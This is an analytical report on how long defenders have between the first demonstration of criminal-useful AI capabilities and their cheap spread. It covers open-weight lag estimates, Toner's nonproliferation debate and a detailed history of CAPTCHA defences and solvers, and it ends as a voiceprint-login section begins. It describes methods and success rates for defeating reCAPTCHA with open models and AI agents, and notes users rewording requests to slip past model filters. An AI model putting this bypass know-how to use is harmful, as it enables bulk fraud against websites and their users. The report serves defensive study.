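# What banks, platforms and governments did before dangerous AI capabilities became cheap

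## The time between a first demonstration and wide availability

Many AI capabilities are at first available only to a few well-equipped groups and later become cheap tools that anyone can use. Some of these capabilities help criminals, including the ability to imitate a particular person's voice, forge photographs and documents, turn software flaws into working break-ins, and solve CAPTCHAs, the website tests meant to admit people and block machines. Between the first public demonstration and the cheap tool, banks, online platforms and governments know roughly what is coming and can prepare. The history of these four capabilities gives some idea of how long this period lasts, what defenders do with it, and how often they are ready in time.

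### Why a capability gets cheaper

The cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, keeps rising, but the cost of matching what an earlier frontier model could do falls quickly. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this difference. Regulators enforcing a rule on frontier models have to track only a few very large projects, while a rule on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, requires them to track more people every year.

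GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train it cost at least $4.6 million. Two years after GPT-3's release, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Costs have probably fallen faster since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

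Using a finished model gets cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes the fall to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. If the price falls fivefold each year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks, so no single rate fits every capability.

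A capability reaches ordinary users by several routes. The developer often sells access first, through a website or a programming interface. The model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse requests and close accounts, though users do find wording that gets past the filters. Rivals then build something as good. According to a count in Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations have trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used, and more developers means more opinions about which safeguards are worth having.

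Some of those rivals publish an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it after that, and a small team can strip out its safeguards cheaply. A model can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Finally, the model or a smaller equivalent fits on a home computer, where no company sees what the user asks for. A capability can also skip most of these stages. If a university group posts its code with its paper, there is no period of paid, supervised access.

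### Three dates and two formulas

Three dates are enough to compare one case with another. The **demonstration date** is the day someone first publicly showed that the capability works. The **availability date** is the day an ordinary person could use it cheaply, without special skill or permission. The **defence date** is the day a protective change was in force, which may be long after the day someone announced it. Two intervals follow:

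L = availability date − demonstration date

R = defence date − availability date

L is the lag, the time that defenders had. R is the response delay, and it is negative if the defence came first.

In an invented example, a university laboratory demonstrates a program on 1 March 2021 that forges handwritten signatures well enough to fool bank clerks. On 1 March 2024 a website starts selling the same thing for $5 a month, so L is 36 months. One bank stops accepting signatures as proof of identity on 1 September 2023, six months before the website opens, so its R is −6 months. A second bank announces the same change on 1 January 2024 but doesn't make it until 1 January 2025, so its R is +10 months. Counting from the announcement would have given an R of −2 months and made the second bank look well prepared, even though its customers were exposed for ten months.

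Adding the two intervals gives the whole time from demonstration to defence:

L + R = defence date − demonstration date

The first bank took 30 months and the second took 46. If the forgery program had spread in four months instead of 36, the first bank, working at the same speed, would have had an R of +26 months. An institution can look prompt in one decade and very late in the next without working any more slowly, because L has shrunk.

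### How long the lag is for AI models in general

Several groups have measured one part of this process for general-purpose language models, which is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, drew one line through the best closed scores over time and another through the best open scores, and measured the horizontal distance between them. Individual cases varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for a while matched the best closed model available.

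In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the closed leader. For each day of the year, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the closed leader had not been significantly better. This method counts near-ties as catching up. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the methods differ and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

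*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found more recently that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any single measurement depends a good deal on its date.

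The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets a series of score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern in October, when it rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight fell on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models probably tune them harder to the public tests. But some results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through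 outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower their scores, and because OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and did the fitting itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag on hacking tasks.

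Many of these open-weight models are too big for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI therefore separately estimated how far the best model that runs on one top-of-the-line gaming graphics card, priced below $2,500, lags behind the frontier. Such a card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of up to about 40 billion parameters if each parameter is compressed to roughly four bits and some memory is set aside for the text in progress. Models of that size trailed the frontier by 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the benchmark. The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, which may be closer to ordinary usefulness than an exam score is. Epoch summarises the lag as "within a year", but adds that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

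### Benchmark scores and criminal tools

None of these numbers measures L for a crime. Most of them count from the day a company releases a closed model, when any paying customer can already use it. A fraudster who can get around the filters doesn't need to wait four months for an open-weight copy. The open-weight lag measures the time until the developer loses control over the capability, which happens after first access and sometimes matters more.

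Measuring from the first public demonstration can also understate the interval, because laboratories sometimes have a capability for months before anyone outside hears of it. Epoch notes that leading companies hold back some of their strongest models. For a narrower technology such as voice cloning, the first demonstration may be an academic paper with audio samples and no product. A usable tool can then take far longer to appear than one chatbot takes to match another. Such a tool may also need only a small specialised model, in which case the most advanced language models have little bearing on it.

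Turning a model that scores well on benchmarks into a tool for stealing money takes further work. Someone has to make it reliable, give it an interface, and sell it to people who cannot program. The thief still needs phone numbers, a plausible story, and a bank account to receive the transfer. The LessWrong analysis speculates that open models lag further behind on real tasks than on any benchmark, including private ones, because the large closed laboratories get more feedback from real customers. If that is right, benchmark lags understate how long it takes for open models to become useful to criminals. But criminals do not always need a frontier model. A cloned voice on a bad phone line only has to convince one frightened relative, and a forger can make many attempts and keep the one that works. The general figures therefore give only a rough scale, months rather than decades, and the dates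 for each capability have to come from its own history.

### Adaptation buffers and the case for nonproliferation

One possible response is to try to stop the spread altogether. Toner answers a paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI). She considers the paper an unusually clear version of a view common among people who work on AI safety. As she summarizes it, advanced AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and enough people want to do such things that some will try. On this view, society cannot currently stop them reliably, and one success could kill thousands or millions, so the only remedy is to keep the dangerous models away from malicious actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would do so by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights,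 and building safeguards into the models.

Toner accepts the premises but not the conclusion. She objects that the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a handful of enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on the spread of AI capabilities would likewise become more invasive as it became less effective.

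Toner instead treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help the operators of power and water systems rework their security, or to tighten the checks on who can order synthetic DNA. She offers these as sketches and says she is an expert in neither field. The buffer is close to L, except that better forecasting can lengthen it by letting defenders start before anyone has demonstrated the capability. Delaying open release makes the buffer end later, and Toner favours that too, as long as nobody mistakes the delay for a permanent barrier.

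Some of Toner's critics reply that defenders need no special preparation because they will always be able to use the next generation of models against attacks made with the last. Toner thinks this works in some cases and to some extent, but a newer model does not protect a water company that has not installed it.

She acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard to make in time. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already on everyone's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She described a gap of a couple of years between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing only a good gaming chip. Epoch measured shorter lags, of a year or less for consumer hardware and a few months for open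 weights, which strengthens her concern about speed.

Toner reports that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is nearly her own view. The remaining disagreement is over how much defenders can get done in a given number of months. If a bank needs five years to replace a login system, a four-month buffer helps little, and adding a year to it is still not enough. Toner gives no past examples with timings, so it is hard to tell how much an extra month helps.

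### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort the ways to prepare by which of five stages they act on: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has further effects. Measures at the first two stages change the AI or who can get it. Adaptation covers the other three and takes the spread of the capability as given. Their running example is a criminal who tries to get a company's secrets by using a language model to write spear-phishing messages, which are emails tailored to deceive one person.

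- **Avoid:** make the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find. The threat of punishment belongs here too, because it works before the act.
- **Defend:** let the attempt happen but make it fail. Software can warn an employee that an email looks suspicious.
- **Remedy:** limit the damage after the attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

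Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any of these measures works. It also helps in interpreting a response delay. A positive R is worst for a measure meant to avoid or defend, since criminals can act in the intervening months without facing it. A remedy that arrives late can still help some of the people already harmed, for instance if a bank refunds old losses as well as new ones.

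### The four cases and their dates

CAPTCHA solving, voice cloning, image forgery and code exploitation suit this kind of measurement because public records show when researchers or companies first demonstrated each capability, when cheap tools followed, and when particular organisations made changes. Requiring such records also makes the group unrepresentative, since it excludes capabilities that never spread and those that governments developed in secret. Biological weapons, which are central to the nonproliferation argument, have no comparable record. Most of the four cases concern fraud and abuse on a scale that institutions can survive and learn from. Weekly fraud losses give a bank a reason to act that a government facing a rare catastrophe may not feel.

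The availability date takes the most judgement. Suppose a research group posts working code, a hobbyist wraps it in a free program the next year, and a company puts it on a website with a monthly fee the year after. Using the code takes skill, so the first date is too early. Whether the hobbyist's program counts depends on how hard it was to install and how good the results were. Reasonable people could choose dates a year apart, so a range is often more accurate than a single day. The defence date is also hard to fix when a law applies in stages or a bank switches over one group of customers at a time.

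An error in the availability date doesn't change the total time from demonstration to defence, because moving that date a year later adds twelve months to L and takes twelve months off R. The total is therefore more certain than either L or R. Whether a defence came before or after wide availability is less certain, especially when R is within a few months of zero.

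## CAPTCHA solving and the tests that websites use to keep out programs

Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from doing things thousands of times over. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The search engine AltaVista used the first one in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) explains that pornography companies and others ran programs that opened thousands of free Yahoo email accounts every minute to send junk mail. Yahoo started showing each applicant a distorted picture of an English word, and opened the account only if they typed the word correctly.

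Websites have since put such tests in front of ticket sales, comment forms and login pages. On a login page the test slows down credential stuffing, in which a program tries passwords stolen from one site on many others. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but require a lot of resources from software. In 2004, the Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard wrote in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that people should pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01%. The limit for programs is so strict because they can fail and retry with almost no penalty, so a program that passes once in a hundred tries can still open as many accounts as its owner wants.

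### Distorted text

Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, took its words from a list of about 600, so even random guessing would have beaten the 0.01% limit. Mori and Malik's program solved it 92% of the time. One version compared the outlines in the picture with stored outlines of the 26 letters, discarded any sequence that no word on the list contained, and chose the remaining word whose letters needed the least bending to fit. Another version matched whole words, which worked better when clutter hid individual letters. On Gimpy, a harder test that asks for three words from a jumble of about seven, they succeeded 33% of the time. The project page, Mori and Malik's *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists press coverage from November and December 2002, so the demonstration slightly predates the paper. By 2004, Moy and colleagues had raised the rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% (*Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving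 Visual CAPTCHAs*).

Yahoo replaced the test in August 2004, about 21 months after the first press report. The new one used random letters and digits with lines and arcs drawn across them. Chellapilla and Simard solved it 45.7% of the time that same year. Their program first had to find the characters in the picture (segmentation) and then identify each one with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. Its overall success rate was therefore

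P = s × rⁿ

where s is the chance of locating all the characters, r the chance of identifying one of them correctly, and n the number of characters. For Yahoo's new test this gives 0.584 × 0.952⁵, or 45.7%. The same approach solved 66.2% of the tests at the email service Mailblocks and 4.9% of those at Ticketmaster and at Google. Google's letters touched each other, so the program located them all in only 10.2% of pictures, although it could identify 89.3% of the letters it did find.

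All of these rates were hundreds of times above the limit. The weak point of the attack was evidently s, so Chellapilla and Simard recommended adding arcs that a program would mistake for parts of letters. Microsoft moved its Hotmail sign-up page to such a design in spring 2004, and it lasted about four years. In *A low-cost attack on a Microsoft captcha*, Yan and El Ahmad (2008) separated the characters in about 80 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer and estimated that a complete attack would succeed more than 60% of the time.

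These academic results took a while to become useful to spammers. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on web forums. It had been on sale since 2006, and its October 2008 version could solve the standard tests of several popular forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their tests, and by June 2010 Xrumer could solve only one of the major ones. A specialised program for reCAPTCHA, a test that many sites used, became public on 15 December 2009 and solved 18% of the puzzles then in use. By 24 January 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its pictures.

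Motoyama and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. With viruses and junk mail, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the much harder task of recognising them. With CAPTCHAs, the website can change its pictures quickly and the attacker has to write a new solver. The researchers judged that careful websites had largely won the contest against software.

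### Paying people to solve them

Spammers got around the technical problem of solving CAPTCHAs by paying people to do it. Motoyama and colleagues found an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver from September 2006, with bids equivalent to about $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Wages fell as employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. A typical offer was $1.50 per thousand in mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, with some workers getting $0.50.

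Suppose a spammer's program encounters a CAPTCHA while opening Gmail accounts. It sends the picture to a retail service such as DeCaptcher, which charges $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs. DeCaptcher passes the picture to a worker on a partner site, who types the answer for a tenth of a cent, and the spammer's program enters it on Google's page. Motoyama and colleagues tested eight such services, mostly for three to four months each. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand, the median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one service got 86–89% right. The whole industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

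CAPTCHA-solving services also adapted quickly to new tests. On 8 December 2009, Microsoft added a test to its Club Bing site that asked visitors to pick out the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. By 17 January, 40 days later, DeCaptcher was selling solutions for $4 per thousand. Anyone with a few dollars could pass CAPTCHAs in bulk from around 2007, well before software could do it reliably. According to Krebs on Security (2012), CAPTCHAs would be ineffective against mass sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

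### Google's own solver and the one-click check

Google, which owned reCAPTCHA, also had a team trying to read house numbers in Street View's street-level photographs. In December 2013 Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a neural network that located, separated and identified characters in one process, directly from the pixels. It transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. Since 2004 the main defence had been to make characters hard to separate, and this no longer helped.

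Google's *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* announced the result on 16 April 2014. Google said that it already looked at several clues besides the typed text, Engadget reported in *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014). It had built this system, called risk analysis, in 2013. Shet's *Are you a robot?* introduced a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot" on 3 December 2014. If the risk analysis found nothing suspicious, one click was enough. Otherwise the visitor had to do a puzzle, such as choosing every photograph that showed a cat. In one week, more than 60% of the reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress and more than 80% at the games shop Humble Bundle got no puzzle.

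The checkbox arrived about twelve months after the paper, and the risk analysis behind it was in use before Google announced the solver. Google had more warning than most defenders because it both ran the test and broke it. However, *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA's users, notes that researchers had beaten the common image tests of the day with 100% accuracy four years before Google adopted an image test as its fallback.

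### How a risk score works

In October 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which has no checkbox and no puzzle of its own. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, describe how it and the older version 2 operate. A login attempt on a site with version 3 goes roughly as follows:

1. A script on the page collects characteristics of the browser, its cookies and traces of earlier browsing, and records how the visitor behaves on the page.
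2. Google's system turns these signals into a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely a person) and returns it to the website.
3. The website compares the score with a threshold that its administrator has chosen. A shop might require 0.5 for logging in and 0.7 for buying concert tickets.
4. A visitor above the threshold notices nothing. For a visitor below it, the site can refuse the request, ask for something else such as a code sent by text message, or fall back on an image puzzle.

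Google does not publish the weight it gives to each signal, so outsiders have to infer it. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), at ETH Zurich, did this in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* by sending the same bot to version 2 under different conditions and counting the puzzles it had to solve before getting through. Working from a single internet address, the bot passed easily about 20 times and then got stuck, with around 200 puzzles in its last run. With a VPN, which gave it a new address for each run, it passed all 100 times, with a median of 13 puzzles. When the bot moved the mouse pointer to each square instead of clicking without any movement, the median fell to 7 for straight paths and 5 for curved ones, though the difference between straight and curved paths may be chance. With cookies and history from a real person's browser, the median fell to 2, the same as for a human tester in the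 same conditions.

The score therefore measures how closely a browser resembles an established Google user's browser, which is only loosely related to whether a person is using it. A criminal who obtains a real user's cookies inherits some of that user's reputation. Someone who deletes cookies, uses a VPN for privacy or has just bought a computer can look like a bot. The checkbox had a similar problem early on. According to *Dazed & Confused*, an attacker could get past it 52,000 to 59,000 times a day from one address. When the score is low, many sites still show an image puzzle, so security depends partly on whether programs can solve that puzzle.

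### Image grids

reCAPTCHA uses two main kinds of image puzzle. One shows nine separate photographs and asks for all those containing, say, a bus. The other cuts a single photograph into sixteen squares and asks for every square that contains part of a motorcycle. In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues solved 70.8% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, at about 19 seconds each. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) raised this to 83.25% of 788 challenges, in about 20 seconds.

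Plesner and colleagues reported in 2024 that their bot, using a VPN, eventually got past reCAPTCHA on Google's demonstration page in 100% of runs, often after several puzzles. They trained YOLO, a freely available program for recognising objects, on about 14,000 labelled pictures covering the 13 kinds of object that reCAPTCHA asks about. The classifier's first guess was right 82.4% of the time. They compare their 100% with the 68–71% of earlier studies, which seems to count individual challenges, so the real improvement was smaller than it looks. For a website, though, the percentage of runs in which a bot gets in matters more.

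Sivakorn returned to the problem with Gottlieb ten years after her first attack, using two open-weight models that need no training on CAPTCHAs. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase, so their program compared each of the nine photographs with "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of something else", and clicked it if the first match was sufficiently better. OWLv2 draws boxes around objects in a picture, which suits the sixteen-square puzzle. On 1,000 hand-labelled puzzles, CLIP got 58% of the nine-photograph kind exactly right, and OWLv2 got 43.5% of the sixteen-square kind. On live websites, with a fresh browser and no Google account, the program got through in 463 of 500 sessions, or 92.6%. It ran on a consumer laptop without a separate graphics card.

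The session rate is so much higher than the accuracy on single puzzles mostly because the site keeps offering new ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one success is enough, the chance of getting through within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.435 and n = 5, this is about 94%, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb allowed up to 20 attempts. They also suggest that Google accepts slightly wrong answers, to be fair to people. The 2021 study found little sign of this when it deliberately added wrong squares. The highest pass rate was 6%, with six right squares and one wrong one.

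The reason the other 37 sessions failed is less clear. Sivakorn and Gottlieb blame the sixteen-square puzzles, because the program passed 99.5% of the sessions that had none but only 86–88% of those in which at least half the puzzles were of that kind. They also say that Google's risk model kept rating the program as suspicious and sending it puzzles until it reached the limit. Both explanations could be true if visitors rated as suspicious are more likely to get sixteen-square puzzles.

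L, the time that defenders had, is about eight years if the demonstration date is 2016 and the availability date is 2024, when the ETH code was published. Running that code still takes some skill, so one could argue that the availability date is 2026, which would make L ten years. For a website that replaced its puzzles with the invisible score of 2018, R is roughly −6 years, because the score came out about six years before the ETH code. A website that still shows puzzles to visitors with low scores has no defence date yet.

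### AI agents and interactive puzzles

AI agents, programs in which a general-purpose model operates a web browser, face a wider variety of tests. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) introduced a benchmark of puzzles that involve dragging pieces, aligning sliders, clicking in a particular order or counting. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agent using models from the first half of 2025 scored about 40% on it, far below people. Also in 2025, a system called Halligan, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types of CAPTCHA, at 2.4 cents per challenge.

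Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tried a solver made only of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the Claude Sonnet 5 model. It solved 191 of 200 nine-photograph puzzles and 101 of 200 sixteen-square ones. Most mistakes on the sixteen-square puzzles involved one to three squares at the edge of an object, where people might also disagree. The solver was often too slow for a live page. It spent an average of 38 seconds on each nine-photograph puzzle and 84 seconds on each sixteen-square one, and a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. Every failure in the small live trial came from running out of time.

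A stronger model had similar difficulties that month. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of an Anthropic security report in which a Claude model with restricted access had to pick the one shape that did not match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly without settling on an answer, and the test expired. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported the same episode. Websites can't count on agents staying this slow, because a small specialised model classifies a picture in under a second and newer agents may get faster. Researchers are also training models to solve CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaMind* generated 16,000 practice puzzles of eight kinds, and *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a large dataset for teaching agents to handle interactive CAPTCHAs.

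Sivakorn and Gottlieb go slightly beyond their evidence when they conclude that someone with no technical skill can now defeat reCAPTCHA just by giving instructions to an AI assistant. Their instructions-only solver uses a ready-made script to control the browser, and they give no success rate for it on live sites. The program that succeeded in 92.6% of sessions is separate software, which they have not released. But they wrote it with an AI assistant's help, so a determined amateur could probably produce something like it.

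### How people compare with programs

Several studies suggest that CAPTCHAs are not especially easy for people, though they are meant to be. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that people often struggled, particularly with the audio versions meant for those who cannot see the pictures. Non-native English speakers were slower, and less accurate on tests built around English. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found average solving times of 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type. People were 50–85% accurate, while programs in published attacks had reached 85–100%, mostly above 96%.

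For distorted text, however, the study measured "accuracy" as agreement between participants. It also compared people in one experiment with programs in other researchers' experiments, and those researchers published their attacks because the attacks worked. Times were closest for image grids, which took people about 18 seconds and the best program 17.5. Participants took 22 seconds when they met the puzzle in the middle of another task, as they would on a real website.

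*Dazed & Confused* reports better results for people. Its users solved reCAPTCHA's image puzzles in 10.4 seconds with 93% accuracy, against 17.5 seconds and 85% for the program in its comparison. The program did better on the checkbox, taking 1.4 seconds with 100% accuracy, against 1.85 seconds and 80% for the users. So people may still have had a small advantage on some puzzles in 2023, but a small advantage isn't much use to a website. A program that gets a single puzzle right half the time will nearly always get in if the website allows several tries, and allowing only one would turn away many customers.

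### Whether broken CAPTCHAs still raise costs

Motoyama and colleagues concede that CAPTCHAs do not keep automated traffic out, but argue that each one reduces the attacker's profit slightly, which is enough to make some kinds of abuse unprofitable. Their example is a spammer who earns about $0.00001 per message, a figure they take from a single study of pharmaceutical spam. If solving a thousand CAPTCHAs costs $1, a new email account costs the spammer $0.001, which takes 100 messages to earn back. If the email provider shuts the account down before then, the spammer loses money.

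Cheap AI should weaken this argument by lowering the price of solutions, but most AI solvers have been more expensive than people. The last column below divides the price by the share of correct answers, assuming the customer also pays for wrong ones.

| Solver | Price per 1,000 attempts | Correct | Price per 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate, human workers, text (2010) | $1 | 88% | $1.14 |
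| DeCaptcher, human workers, cats and dogs (2010) | $4 | 46.5% | $8.60 |
| Halligan with GPT-4o, 26 types (2025) | $24 | 60.7% | $39.54 |
| Claude Code, nine photographs (2026) | $150 | 95.5% | $157 |
| Claude Code, sixteen squares (2026) | $268 | 50.5% | $531 |
| CLIP and OWLv2 on a laptop (2026) | electricity | 58% and 43.5% | electricity |

The puzzles differ and the human prices are 16 years old, so only the large gaps are meaningful. At Halligan's price, the spammer in the example would have to send nearly 4,000 messages per account to break even. Motoyama and colleagues did a similar calculation for software in 2010. A solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hiring people at $0.50 per thousand, and the website would change the puzzle long before that.

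Only the models that run on a laptop undercut human labour, and they save less than one might expect. At the speeds Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured, counting failed sessions, a laptop running one session at a time would get past reCAPTCHA about 830 times a day. In 2010 the cheapest human service would have solved that many text puzzles for about a dollar, so the price was already close to zero before AI had much to do with it. A laptop could run several browsers at once, however. A general solver also needs no retraining, so websites can no longer stop it by changing the pictures, and that may matter more than the price.

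That small cost probably did deter some people. Motoyama and colleagues say that Gmail accounts used to sell for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, so a solving price of $1 or $2 per thousand took a noticeable share of the revenue. They also report that after Google began asking for a code by text message when sign-ups looked suspicious, such accounts became hard to find at any price. The text messages apparently had the stronger effect, while the CAPTCHA was an inexpensive first filter that spared most users the more annoying check. A tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA is too little to deter a ticket tout who makes $50 on each resold ticket, or a thief with a list of stolen bank passwords.

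CAPTCHAs also take up legitimate visitors' time. At 18 seconds each, a thousand image puzzles take visitors five hours in total, while an attacker spends only about a dollar to get the same number solved. The argument that CAPTCHAs work by raising attackers' costs is correct for low-value bulk abuse, such as comment spam on small blogs, but for little else.

### Device tokens, signed agents and proof of personhood

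Since 2022 companies have offered several alternatives that do not ask the visitor to solve anything. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced Turnstile in September 2022. It runs small checks inside the browser, such as doing a short calculation and testing whether the browser behaves like the one it identifies itself as, and rarely shows the visitor more than a box to tick. Bots that control a real browser can pass many of these checks, so Cloudflare has to keep adjusting them.

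Device-issued tokens arrived on iPhones in the same month. When a website requests a token, the phone gets Apple to confirm that it is a genuine device in good standing. A separate company then issues a signed token, which the phone passes to the site. The cryptography prevents Apple from learning which site the person is visiting and the site from learning who the person is, so the process reveals much less than a browsing history does. But because the token verifies a device, a criminal with many phones can collect many tokens, while people with old, cheap or heavily modified devices may have none and have to solve a CAPTCHA instead.

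AI agents create a different problem, because a website may want to admit many of them. A travel site, for example, might be glad to sell a ticket to a customer's assistant. In 2025 Cloudflare and others began to support a scheme in which an agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs every request the agent makes. The website can then check which company is responsible and set rules for each one. OpenAI adopted such signatures for its ChatGPT agent that year. Signatures help a site recognise well-behaved agents, but criminals will not sign their requests, and the site still has to decide how to treat unsigned traffic, which might come from a person. Websites may also shut out small developers' agents if they come to trust only a few large companies.

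In June 2026, TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* reported that Cloudflare was working with the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft, and the shopping platform Shopify, on a protocol to replace CAPTCHAs. The group still planned to submit the protocol for standardisation, so the announcement does not yet count as a defence.

The most ambitious proposals would establish that each visitor is a distinct human being. An issuer would check each applicant once, using identity papers or a body scan, and give them a single credential that they could show to websites without revealing their name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, began scanning irises for this purpose in field tests in 2021 and launched publicly in 2023. Data-protection authorities in several countries have ordered it to stop. People without papers, or unwilling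 to have their eyes scanned, would be left out, which would be a serious problem if email or banking came to require the credential. People could also sell or rent their credentials. The businesses that paid people in Bangladesh and India a fraction of a cent to read distorted words could presumably pay them for the use of a credential, and limiting each person to one would raise the price but not end the trade.

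Risk scores, the most widespread replacement, weaken privacy because they reward people for letting Google recognise them. In the ETH experiment, a browser with a history and a logged-in account faced far fewer puzzles than a clean one. *Dazed & Confused* goes further and calls reCAPTCHA v2 a source of tracking cookies and free image labelling disguised as a security service. That is a claim about Google's motives, which the study's timings cannot establish.

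Puzzles are still common. According to figures that Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite from the 2025 Halligan paper, more than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and 94% of those use visual challenges. The count covers websites that can show a puzzle, though most of their visitors may never see one. Those who do have low scores, as bots tend to. Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported their attack to Google on 6 September 2026. They argue that the fallback puzzle has become the weakest part of the system, because a bot that fails the invisible check can still get through by solving it.

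## Voiceprint logins at banks and tax offices

Banks have usually identified telephone callers by asking for a date of birth, a PIN or a mother's maiden name. Customers forget the answers, and thieves can often look them up. In the mid-2010s several banks and tax offices began to recognise callers by their voices instead. At about the same time, researchers showed that software could copy a particular person's voice.

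### How a voiceprint login works

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sold call centres a system of this kind called Voice ID. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, it worked as follows:

1. The first time a customer called, an employee confirmed who they were in some older way, such as a code sent by text message.
2. The software listened until it had 30 seconds of the customer's speech, not counting silences. It turned this into a voiceprint, a numerical description of features such as rhythm, pitch, intonation and loudness.
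3. When someone later called and claimed to be that customer, the software made a new voiceprint from 10 seconds of speech and compared it with the stored one.
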